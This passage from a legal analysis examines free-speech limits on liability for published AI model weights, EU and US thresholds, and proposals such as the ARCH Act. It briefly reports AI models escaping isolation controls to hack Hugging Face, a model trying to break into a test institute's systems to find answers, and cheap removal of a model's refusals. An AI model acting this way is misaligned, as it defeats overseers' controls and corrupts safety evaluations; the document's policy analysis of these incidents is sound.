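| Licence before publication | Courts presume it is unconstitutional unless it has strict safeguards | The government needs only a rational reason |
| Ban | Very strict review if the ban targets ideas, more lenient review if it targets what the model does | The government needs only a rational reason |
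| Damages after harm | The result depends on the publisher's fault and on whether the claim targets ideas | Ordinary liability law applies |

A licence requirement is a prior restraint, which lets the government stop speech before it happens. Courts distrust prior restraints because an official can silence someone before any harm has occurred and before a judge has considered the matter. Applicants may also censor themselves to stay on good terms with the licensing office. Under the rules challenged in *Bernstein*, officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied once they referred an application to the president, and no court could review a refusal.

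The Supreme Court set out three safeguards for systems that require approval before publication in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. Any restraint before a court decision must last only for a short, fixed period. Court review must be quick. The censor, not the speaker, must go to court and prove that the speech may be suppressed.

A licensing law for weights could meet these conditions, but only if it were weaker. For example, it might let a developer publish a model unless regulators tested it and proved it dangerous within 60 days. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* suggests aircraft certification and the staged approval of medicines as templates for licensing AI. Under those systems the manufacturer normally has to prove that its product is safe, so a court could strike down a law that copied them closely if it decided that weights are speech. American export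 rules make an exception for widely disseminated software. According to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, this exception reflects First Amendment values.

A ban is somewhat easier to defend, because the legislature has to define in advance what it forbids and officials have less freedom to favour some publishers over others. A ban on models that can break into computer networks without human help would target a function, as the DVD order did. A ban on models that contain too much about viruses looks more like a ban on information. A court might uphold it only if the government showed that it served a compelling purpose, which preventing a pandemic certainly is, and that no narrower rule would work. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating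 open-weight models.

Damages interfere with publication less than a ban does, because the developer can publish first and a court steps in only after someone claims to have been injured. But a large award can deter speech as effectively as a ban. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court overturned a $500,000 award that an Alabama jury had given an official over errors in a newspaper advertisement. The award was a thousand times the maximum fine under the state's criminal libel law. The Court held that public officials can win such cases only if the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

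Strict liability is especially vulnerable to this objection. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not make publishers liable for defamation without some fault. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. The Court feared that booksellers would sell only what they had time to inspect. A site that hosts hundreds of thousands of models could make the same argument against being held strictly liable for harms from any of them.

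Publishers still have to obey general laws. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers named a source after promising him anonymity. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect them from damages, because the law on broken promises applies to everyone. Negligence law also applies to everyone, so a developer that skipped basic safety tests would struggle to argue that a lawsuit over the resulting injury singled out its speech.

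### The mushroom guide and the murder manual

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which wild ones were safe to eat, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected their claims against the book's American publisher, which had neither written nor edited it. The court held that strict product liability does not cover the ideas in a book, and that a publisher has no duty to check whether its authors are right.

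The court distinguished the mushroom guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. It compared a chart to a compass, and the guide to a book on using a compass. It also suggested in passing that software might be a product if it fails to do what it was designed for.

A model can resemble either the mushroom guide in *Winter* or an aeronautical chart. When it gives advice about wild mushrooms, it is much like the guide, but when it controls a drug pump, it is closer to the chart. The developer is also in a weaker position than the publisher in *Winter*, which imported a book someone else had written. The developer trained the model and could have tested it, so it is more like an author.

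The other case, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), arose from three murders in 1993. A man hired a contract killer to murder his former wife and their disabled eight-year-old son, and the killer also shot the boy's nurse. The killer had followed *Hit Man*, an instruction manual published by Paladin Press. The Fourth Circuit allowed the families to sue the publisher for aiding and abetting the murders. Paladin had conceded, only for the purpose of seeking dismissal, that it intended criminals to use the book. It later settled and stopped selling the book.

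Few developers who publish weights intend anyone to commit a crime. Most hope that nobody will misuse their models, even if they expect that someone will. A person who retrains a model to write ransomware and advertises it to extortionists might intend crimes to follow, and *Rice* would be a strong precedent against them.

Knowledge is a harder issue because the Fourth Circuit warned that the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" of misuse. That could help the volunteers in the railway case, who knew from testing that their model was dangerous but did not want an attack. A free speech defence could therefore threaten what is otherwise the strongest negligence claim of the four. The families could reply that they object to the volunteers' failure to act on a test result, not to any idea the volunteers expressed. They could also argue that knowing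 about a specific, lethal danger is much worse than knowing that people sometimes misuse information.

A model's general usefulness helps the developer's defence. A jury could infer Paladin's intent from *Hit Man* itself because the book had so little lawful use, but nobody could infer such an intent from a model that mostly helps people write letters and software. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by offering Islamic State the same services as everyone else, even if they knew it used them. That decision interpreted an antiterrorism statute, not the First Amendment, but a developer could use similar reasoning against an aiding-and-abetting claim. The reasoning is less useful against a negligence claim, which does not require the developer to have helped the attacker deliberately.

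### What *Garcia* decided about chatbot output

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a Florida court treated a chatbot as a product, was also an early test of whether free speech rights protect a chatbot's output. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The company asked the court to dismiss her claims, arguing that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

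In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the app's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. She also allowed product liability claims over the app's design, such as its failure to verify users' ages, but not over the ideas in its conversations.

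The ruling left open the possibility that chatbot output is sometimes speech, and the judge could have reached a different conclusion after seeing the evidence. Other courts do not have to follow a trial judge's decision, and no appeals court had reviewed this one when the company and the family agreed to settle in January 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* notes that it is still unclear when First Amendment law protects machine output that contains no meaningful human expression.

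Barthold thinks AI output is protected because people have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. The law professor Peter Salib argues that output is not protected speech unless it communicates something from a protected speaker. In his view, the First Amendment would still apply, but less strictly, as it does to loudspeakers and other tools that help people speak. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives an example in which ChatGPT names Paul as the best Beatle even though the user and everyone at OpenAI disagree, so it is hard to say whose opinion that is.

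### Output and weights are separate questions

A court could protect a model's output without protecting its weights. Rozenshtein gives the example of a video game, which the government could not ban from sale even though its object code is not itself protected speech. A rule against distributing weights might similarly violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model. Rozenshtein thinks this will rarely happen, because most people use models through a company's servers. That argument is less convincing for a hospital that cannot send patient data elsewhere, or for the cassava farmers who have no network connection.

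Different injuries also raise different free speech questions. The model's answers harmed the woman with epilepsy, so her claim concerns its output. The commands an attacker's model sends to shut down a hospital's computers do not express an idea to anyone, so a free speech defence based on that output is weak. If the patients' families argue that the developer should never have published the model, their claim concerns the weights. The developer, which had no part in the attack, could then rely on the code cases.

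A user's right to receive speech is also a weaker defence against damages than against a ban, because people who have already downloaded a model can keep using it after a court orders the developer to pay for an injury. The award may still discourage future releases.

### The European position

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information. A government may restrict this freedom if the restriction has a basis in law, serves an accepted purpose such as public safety, and is necessary in a democratic society. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), a case about satellite television, the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 10 covers the means of transmitting information as well as its content. The Court could therefore apply Article 10 to weights without deciding whether the numbers themselves express ideas. The outcome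 would then depend largely on whether the restriction was proportionate.

The Court does not forbid prior restraints, but it said in *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991) that they call for the most careful scrutiny. Damages can also violate Article 10. In *Tolstoy Miloslavsky v. United Kingdom* (1995), the Court found that a libel award of £1.5 million did so, partly because English law then had too few safeguards against excessive awards. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), it accepted an award of €320 against a news site over threatening comments from readers.

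A large award for bodily injury should be easier to justify than the one in *Tolstoy*, because medical bills and lost income can be measured. Governments also have a duty to protect people's lives. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the Court held Turkey responsible after a methane explosion at a rubbish tip killed 39 people, and said that states must regulate dangerous activities. A government could cite that duty to defend liability for dangerous models.

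European law gives researchers additional protection. Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires that scientific research be free of constraint, and Germany's constitution protects science without listing any exceptions. In *Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998), manufacturers had complained about a researcher's statements on the dangers of microwave ovens, and Swiss courts restricted what he could say. The European Court of Human Rights held that the restriction violated Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

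Scientific freedom is a stronger argument against banning the publication of model weights than against requiring compensation for the harm they cause. In 2010, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld a law under which people who grow genetically modified crops can owe their neighbours compensation for contamination, even if they were not careless. The court accepted that the law interfered with scientific freedom but found the interference justified. This suggests that Germany could also make a university pay for injuries caused by a model it published. Apart from any economic objection, the university could still argue that liability heavy enough to stop it publishing research altogether would violate its scientific freedom.

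### Liability rules most likely to survive

The safest rule is negligence liability for physical harm, based on what the developer did before release. A court can decide whether the developer ran reasonable tests without judging any idea. A claim that the release itself was careless is riskier, because the developer could have avoided liability only by not publishing. That claim should be easier to defend if the developer's own tests had revealed a specific and lethal danger.

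Strict liability has the best chance when a model causes harm by acting, for example by changing a patient's medication order. *Winter* supports treating such harm differently, because it separated tools from ideas. A legislature could write this distinction into a statute by covering harm from what software does and excluding harm that occurs only because a person reads and believes a text. The exclusion would have a considerable drawback, because the woman with epilepsy would have to prove negligence, even though hers was the only one of the four claims that removing the EU exemption could rescue.

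When a model gives a criminal useful information, a liability statute would be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if it required proof that the developer knew of a grave danger or recklessly ignored it. The punitive damages Weil proposes for near misses would be harder to defend, because they charge developers for disasters that never happened. *Gertz* also restricts punitive damages against publishers who were only careless.

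Extending a general liability rule to freely released models is safer under the First Amendment than creating a special burden for them. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on paper and ink that fell almost entirely on a few large newspapers, although newspapers must pay the same general taxes as everyone else. A law that made every developer liable on the same terms would resemble a general tax. Strict liability only for developers who publish their weights would be easier to challenge, but the government could point out that these developers cannot monitor or withdraw their models.

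Courts could strike down a requirement that developers buy insurance before publishing weights, because it would work like a licence. In *Collin v. Smith* (1978), federal courts prevented the town of Skokie, Illinois, from requiring neo-Nazi demonstrators to buy $350,000 of insurance that they could not obtain. A university that could not find an insurer for its model would make the same argument, and might win if courts treat weights as speech.

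## Limiting the exemption by computing power, capability or size of harm

A legislature could keep the exemption for ordinary freely released models and end it for a model that took a great deal of computing power to train, can do something very dangerous, or has caused a disaster. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, but it can measure the model's abilities only once the model exists, and nobody knows the size of a harm until it has happened.

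Limits of this kind have become more relevant because the idea of strict liability for AI companies is spreading. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) links the idea's popularity to a series of incidents with AI agents and warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development.

### Counting operations

A compute threshold is a legal trigger set by the number of operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The usual estimate for a language model is

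operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens.

A token is a fragment of text, often part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to process the text and four more to work out how to adjust the weight. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI published in 2025, uses 32 billion of its weights for each token and learned from 15.5 trillion tokens. Its main training run therefore took about

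6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

To apply a limit based on computing power, a regulator has to rely on the records of the developer or of the company that rented out the computers. Anyone who downloads a model can work out how many weights it uses, but not how much text it learned from. Outside estimates can be badly wrong. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high.

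Compute thresholds are at least easy to apply, and the amount of compute a developer uses also indicates how much money it has. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. Hobbyists and almost all universities would fall below a threshold at that level, and developers above it can usually pay substantial damages.

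### The open-source rules in the EU AI Act

The AI Act already uses a compute threshold to limit a concession for open-source models. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes the law as risk-based rules for developers and deployers. Developers of general-purpose models must normally write technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53(2) lifts the first two duties if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model and the developer publishes its weights and information about its architecture and use. A developer outside the EU that meets these conditions also doesn't need to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, which may leave a European victim with one fewer defendant.

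These concessions end if the model poses "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that it does if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that number, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception. If the model is treated as posing systemic risk, the developer must test it, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as test results and the number of users.

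All of these are safety duties, and the Act gives an injured person no claim for damages when they are breached. Crossing 10²⁵ operations also has no effect under the revised Directive, so a noncommercial model can lose its concessions under the Act and still be exempt under the Directive.

The EU could connect the two laws by denying the liability exemption to models with systemic risk. The Commission has to publish a list of these models, so victims and insurers could check whether a model was on it. But the amendment would also have to treat a noncommercial release as placing a product on the market, or the developer could still use the defence in Article 11 of the Directive. The AI Act has a similar weakness because its definitions also refer to commercial activity, although the Commission's 2025 guidelines give uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the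 market.

The Act also defines the capabilities that create systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models. Open-weight models usually trail those by some months, so the developer of one that took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train could argue that it doesn't qualify as a systemic-risk model, however dangerous it is.

### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. The bill gave victims no new right to sue and left enforcement mainly to the state's attorney general.

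Its most disputed rule concerned modified models. Someone who retrained a covered model became responsible for the result as its developer only if the retraining used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer's duty to take reasonable care also covered the altered version, even if a stranger had made it.

The rule addressed a real problem, because removing a model's refusals costs very little. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues did it to the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. If the law had treated everyone who made such a change as the new developer, victims would have had a claim against someone known only by a username instead of a company they could find. But the threshold was so high that the original developer would still have been responsible for a model that someone else had spent $9 million training to attack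 power grids. That is hard to defend unless the original developer could have foreseen the change.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it regulated models by size and cost when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

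### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) would compensate victims directly. The Institute published it in July 2026 as a model bill, a draft that any US state could adopt. It would declare the development and release of frontier AI models an abnormally dangerous activity and make their developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims could sue without proving negligence or a defect.

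The bill has no exemption for free or noncommercial releases. It limits liability in three other ways, all of which the victim has to satisfy:

- **The developer** must have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. The number is in square brackets in the draft, so each state can choose its own.
- **The model** must be able to work in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing a catastrophe.
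- **The harm** must include at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage.

The capability condition adds little after a disaster, because a model that has caused a catastrophe was evidently capable of causing one. The compute condition matters much more and, unusually, applies to the developer. A company that has made one run of more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer, and it is then also liable for its smaller models if they are dangerous enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, instead describes the threshold as applying to the model itself. A court would follow the bill's text, but the two versions would cover very different sets of models.

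Under the ARCH Act, if several frontier developers contributed to a model, for example because one retrained another's, each is liable to the victims for the whole loss, and they can divide the cost among themselves afterwards. In the earlier example, the developer that would owe only $600 million of the $2 billion in many states would probably owe all of it under the Act.

Universities are exempt, along with integrators, cloud companies, users and anyone else who is not a frontier developer. The university exemption currently makes little difference. Apertus, a large open model that Swiss universities published in 2025, took only about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below the threshold. The exemption also uses an American statutory definition that covers only institutions in the US, so a Swiss university that crossed the threshold would not benefit from it. Nonprofit and state-funded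 laboratories have no exemption.

#### Special limits for open weights

Under the bill, a developer that publishes a model's weights is liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from the model or anything derived from it, if the harm occurs within five years of release. The foreseeability and five-year limits do not apply to developers that keep their weights private.

The five-year limit sensibly prevents the developer from being liable indefinitely, a risk that an insurer could hardly price. After five years a model will usually be far behind newer ones, but it will be just as able to help someone make a weapon as on the day of its release.

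The foreseeability limit is harder to justify, because it brings back an argument that strict liability was supposed to avoid. The bill bars developers from arguing in their defence that a model acted unexpectedly, yet if a published model causes harm that nobody could foresee, the harm may not be covered. Victims might try to rely on the bill's general rule, which covers "all catastrophic harm", but a court would probably apply the specific rule for open weights.

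Together, these limits give developers another reason to publish their models' weights. A developer that does so is already harder to sue because it has no logs of how the model is used, and under the ARCH Act it would also face narrower liability than a company that kept control of its model.

### Which models the thresholds would catch

Published figures allow a rough comparison of some well-known models. The numbers for the three Chinese models come from the formula above and cover only the main training run. Meta reported its own numbers.

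| Model | Operations | EU presumption (over 10²⁵) | Test on the model (over 10²⁶) | ARCH Act's test on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | Only if Meta has made a run over 10²⁶ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No | Only if DeepSeek has |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | No | No | Only if Moonshot has |
| GLM-5 (Z.AI, 2026) | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No | Only if Z.AI has |
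| Most 2026 Claude models (closed) | Under 10²⁶ | Depends on the model | No | Yes, if any Anthropic run exceeded 10²⁶ |

The EU's presumption applies to the wrong model here. It covers Llama 3.1 because that is the only one of the four open-weight models in this list trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Llama 3.1 is now far behind the leading models, and DeepSeek-V3 beat it on most of the tests in DeepSeek's technical report with less than a tenth of the computing power.

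Newer open-weight models may have crossed that line. GLM-5.3, which produced working attacks on the Firefox browser, is in the same series as GLM-5 and would have needed only about 50% more computing power than GLM-5 to cross it. To pass 10²⁶, GLM-5.3 would have needed nearly 15 times as much computing power as GLM-5, and Kimi K3.1 Pro would have needed more than 33 times as much as Kimi K2.

Kaplan's statement is the best evidence that 10²⁶ is too high a threshold for a test on individual models. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If some of the most capable models are below the threshold, open-weight models that match them a few months later can easily be below it too. Kaplan also thinks better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, so a fixed threshold will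 miss more models each year.

The ARCH Act's test on the developer partly solves this problem. The word "most" suggests that at least one Claude model went over 10²⁶, in which case the bill would cover all sufficiently dangerous Claude models. But the bill doesn't apply at all to a developer that has never done a training run that large, even if its model is as capable as Anthropic's. The test therefore works best against large American companies and may well miss the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open weights.

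A state could lower the threshold to 10²⁵ or 10²⁴ operations. At the prices above, a run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $1.4 million, so the law would begin to cover small companies and research groups that could never pay for a catastrophe. It would also cover Llama 3.1 and many other models that pose little danger, though their developers would owe nothing unless a disaster occurred.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) raises another objection to thresholds. It argues that they create a "regulatory cliff", past which open developers face uncertain liability with no clear way to comply. This is a fair criticism of laws that require reasonable care without explaining what that means. It applies less to strict liability, where the developer knows it will have to pay. The article also relies on the claim that even the best models gave criminals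 only negligible help, which was easier to believe in August 2025 than after a year of AI-assisted hacking.

### Distillation and later changes

A developer can make a small model much more capable by training it on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. The small model gains some of the larger one's abilities without anyone repeating the larger one's training.

The AI Act tries to count some of this work, because recital 111 includes the computing power spent on generating artificial training data. It rarely adds up to much. Suppose a model that uses 100 billion weights per token writes a trillion tokens of training text. Writing takes about two operations per weight, so the total is

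2 × 100 billion × 1 trillion = 2 × 10²³ operations.

Adding that would raise Kimi K2's figure from 3.0 × 10²⁴ to 3.2 × 10²⁴, still less than a third of the EU threshold.

The ARCH Act can hold a frontier developer liable for a model that someone else distilled from its own, unless the connection is too remote. This prevents a large company from avoiding liability by publishing a small copy of its most powerful model. However, the bill applies whether or not the developer agreed to the distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and another Chinese company of training on answers obtained from Claude through fraudulent accounts. If an attacker used a model made in this way, and the model's publisher had never done a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, Anthropic could be the only company liable under the bill, even though it had kept its weights private and forbidden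 the copying. Anthropic would argue that its contribution was too remote. A state could resolve this by excluding from liability any distillation that the developer had taken reasonable steps to prevent.

Modifiers will almost always fall below any compute threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, someone who retrains a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the original computing power. For Kimi K2 that is about 10²⁴ operations, or $1.4 million at the prices above. Someone who spends a few hundred dollars removing refusals is far below that. The ARCH Act also exempts such a person, unless they are themselves a frontier developer, and leaves the original developer to pay. This is better for victims, who probably couldn't find the modifier, but it means the threshold doesn't protect developers from liability for what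 other people do to their models.

### Liability for models that can attack on their own

A law could instead base the limit on what a model can do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested something similar. According to Stanciuc's summary of Politico's reporting, he floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. He raised the idea after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

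A capability trigger would cover models that the compute thresholds probably miss. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did well in simulated attacks on better-protected networks, would be a candidate however much compute was used to train it. The trigger would not cover a small model for identifying crop diseases, even if its training had used 10²⁶ operations.

OpenAI has mixed interests here. Its models carried out the attack that prompted the suggestion, so it would be one of the first companies covered. But it can monitor its customers and cut them off, which competitors that publish weights can't do. Kahn reports that Altman has warned of "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" caused by powerful open-source models. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on capability, with independent assessment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI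 safety rules before it adjourns*).

It is unclear whether Altman means strict liability or some form of negligence, and whether the framework would cover noncommercial developers. The framework also concerns only cyberattacks, so a model that gave someone expert help with a biological weapon would need a separate trigger. "On its own" would be the wrong test for biology, because the danger comes from what the model enables a person to do.

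### How reliable capability tests are

The developer, a government institute or a private laboratory can test a model's capabilities. Published weights make this easier because anyone with the necessary hardware can run the tests without the developer's permission. A regulator can therefore test Moonshot's Kimi, a Chinese model, even if it can't verify how much computing power Moonshot used to train it.

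A good result in a test says less about published weights than about a hosted model, because attackers can try again as often as they like. Suppose a model succeeds in only 5% of its attempts to break into a certain kind of network. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

One run by GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46 in an earlier test, and at that price 20 attempts would cost $920. A law that classed a model as dangerous only if its success rate was above 50% would not cover this one. The success rate in a single attempt is still a poor guide to the danger, even though real attempts are not fully independent and a network's owner may notice the early failures.

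Short tests can also miss an ability by chance. A model that succeeds at a task a quarter of the time would fail every trial in about 6% of ten-trial tests. Evaluators can run more trials, but these cost money, and a developer that wants to stay exempt has no reason to pay for them.

Models sometimes cheat as well. Porcaro mentions a cybersecurity test in which a model tried to break into the UK AI Security Institute's testing systems to find the answers to an impossible task. Such cheating makes the score meaningless, although it also shows something about what the model can do.

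Testing can cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models behind the Hugging Face attack were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their full hacking ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them. Any law that depends on such tests will lead to more of them, some run by developers with much less money for security than OpenAI.

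People may also improve a model after its release, so a statute would have to say whether a court should judge the model's abilities as they were at publication or at the time of the attack. The earlier date is fairer to developers, who could rely on a test that found no dangerous abilities. The later date protects victims better but makes the developer liable for tools and techniques that other people invented. A compromise would count only improvements that were already possible at release, even if nobody had tried them, but experts would often disagree about which those were.

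These problems matter less for liability than for licensing. A licensing office has to predict what a model might do, whereas a court hearing a claim can also look at what it did. If investigators find that a model broke into a hospital's network by itself, the court doesn't need a benchmark to establish that the model was capable of it. Tests would mainly affect developers' decisions before release, by helping them judge whether they were likely to lose the exemption.

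### Proposals in the US Senate

The Hugging Face attack also led to proposals in Congress. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, announced a bill on 29 September 2026 and promoted it the next day at a hearing on attacks by AI agents. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would apply criminal penalties for hacking to both. Hawley had introduced it with the Democrat Chris Murphy by 1 October, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

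Hawley's description of the idea, "if you break it, you pay for it," sounded like strict liability (quoted in Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). A recklessness standard is much weaker than strict liability. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence, and victims can already sue for negligence without the bill. The volunteers who ignored a warning in the railway case might qualify as reckless, but a nonprofit that never thought to test its model probably wouldn't. A recklessness standard would, however, be easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge.

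Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that criminal law may be of limited use because hacking offences often require proof of intent, a standard written for human defendants. He encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

Other senators were considering a duty of care. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a plan to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Such a demand would not compensate victims, but a statutory duty could help them indirectly if Congress allowed private claims to rely on it, because some courts might otherwise rule that a developer owed them no duty.

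Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a separate bill on testing in September 2025. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) says that developers of advanced systems would have to submit information to the Energy Department before deploying them. The department would also evaluate the risk of serious incidents. An official finding that a model was dangerous could trigger liability, though the bill doesn't use it that way. As introduced, the bill also defined advanced systems as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By Kaplan's account, that would leave out most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The government would therefore measure capability only in models above a training compute threshold, which is itself a poor test of capability.

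The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin in 2025, is the broadest of these proposals. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* describes it as creating a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI systems. A claim would not require a catastrophe or a powerful model, so the act could in principle help someone injured at home. But if courts read a commercial requirement into it, as they do with state product liability law, it might not help victims of freely released models.

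All of these bills faced obstacles to passage. Roll Call notes that Hawley's position put him at odds with the White House and much of his party. Other Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China.

### Triggers based on the harm

Limiting the exemption by size or kind of harm doesn't require predicting which models will be dangerous. The exemption covers each freely released model unless it causes harm of the specified size or kind, and a court decides whether the harm meets that threshold. Developers of harmless models never have to count computing operations or run capability tests to keep their protection.

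The ARCH Act mostly uses the size of the harm, which creates a sharp cutoff. If courts award $1 million for each death, an attack that kills 99 people costs the developer nothing under the bill, while one that kills 100 costs it $100 million. The families of the 99 have lost just as much, but they would have to sue for negligence or show that the attack also disrupted critical infrastructure.

Deaths can also be added up over twelve months across all of one developer's models, so a hundred unrelated suicides linked to a company's chatbots could count as a catastrophe. This is generous to victims but difficult to apply, because someone has to connect each death to the same developer, and the first families to sue won't know whether enough others will follow. A company's logs might help establish the number if it hosts the model, but nobody has a list of users when the weights are published,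 and many of the deaths might never become known.

In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Mackenzie Arnold, then at the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group, recommended a trigger based on the kind of harm. Arnold proposed strict liability for developers and some deployers when AI contributes to an attack on critical infrastructure or to harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Congress had done something similar for releases of hazardous chemicals. The proposal sets no minimum number of deaths, so the family of one person killed with a chemical weapon could claim. But it would not cover a massacre with ordinary guns, however many people died, unless the attack hit critical infrastructure.

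Arnold chose these harms because they are so serious that whoever makes them possible should bear the cost, and because criminals can rarely pay. Naming the crimes in a statute also makes it harder for a developer to put all the blame on the criminal, since the developer can hardly call an attack unforeseeable when the law already lists it.

Arnold also asked Congress to consider strict liability for the malicious use of both stolen and openly published weights. If the law covered only stolen weights, a company could escape liability by publishing its weights, because "what has been published openly can't be stolen." Arnold recognised that open publication is a major source of innovation, and suggested that Congress could soften the rule by letting developers apply for a safe harbour or by limiting liability to the largest developers and leaving out smaller open-source platforms.

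Arnold would base liability on how the harm came about, making developers strictly liable when a model copies itself to other computers, alters itself, spreads or pursues goals of its own. This suits cases with no human wrongdoer and avoids most of the free-speech difficulty. But it could be hard to decide which cases qualify. For example, an agent that changes a patient's medication order because it misread a chart is acting without supervision, but it is hardly pursuing its own goals.

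Under any trigger based on the size of the harm, the victim must still prove which model was involved. Such a trigger also keeps strict liability's drawback of deterring worthwhile releases. In the earlier example of a release decision, the whole risk is catastrophic, so a solvent developer still wouldn't publish the safer model.

### What the triggers would change for the four victims

The four invented cases in the table show how differently these rules would work, assuming that each applies to noncommercial developers and that Altman's version would be strict.

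| Case | ARCH Act | Arnold's rule for infrastructure and weapons | Liability for models that can attack alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Home user | No, because the harm is too small | No | No |
| 2. App customer | No, because the harm is too small | No | No |
| 3. Hospital attack | Only if the company has made a run over 10²⁶ and the disruption is significant enough | Yes, once the families can identify the model | Yes, if the model could carry out such an attack alone and the families can identify it |
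| 4. Railway attack | No, because the group is too small | Probably, as an attack on infrastructure | No, because it was not a cyberattack |

None of these rules helps the home user, although the EU exemption hurts her most. They all reserve strict liability for disasters or dangerous models, and she has an ordinary injury from an ordinary model. To help her, a legislature would have to narrow the exemption in some other way.

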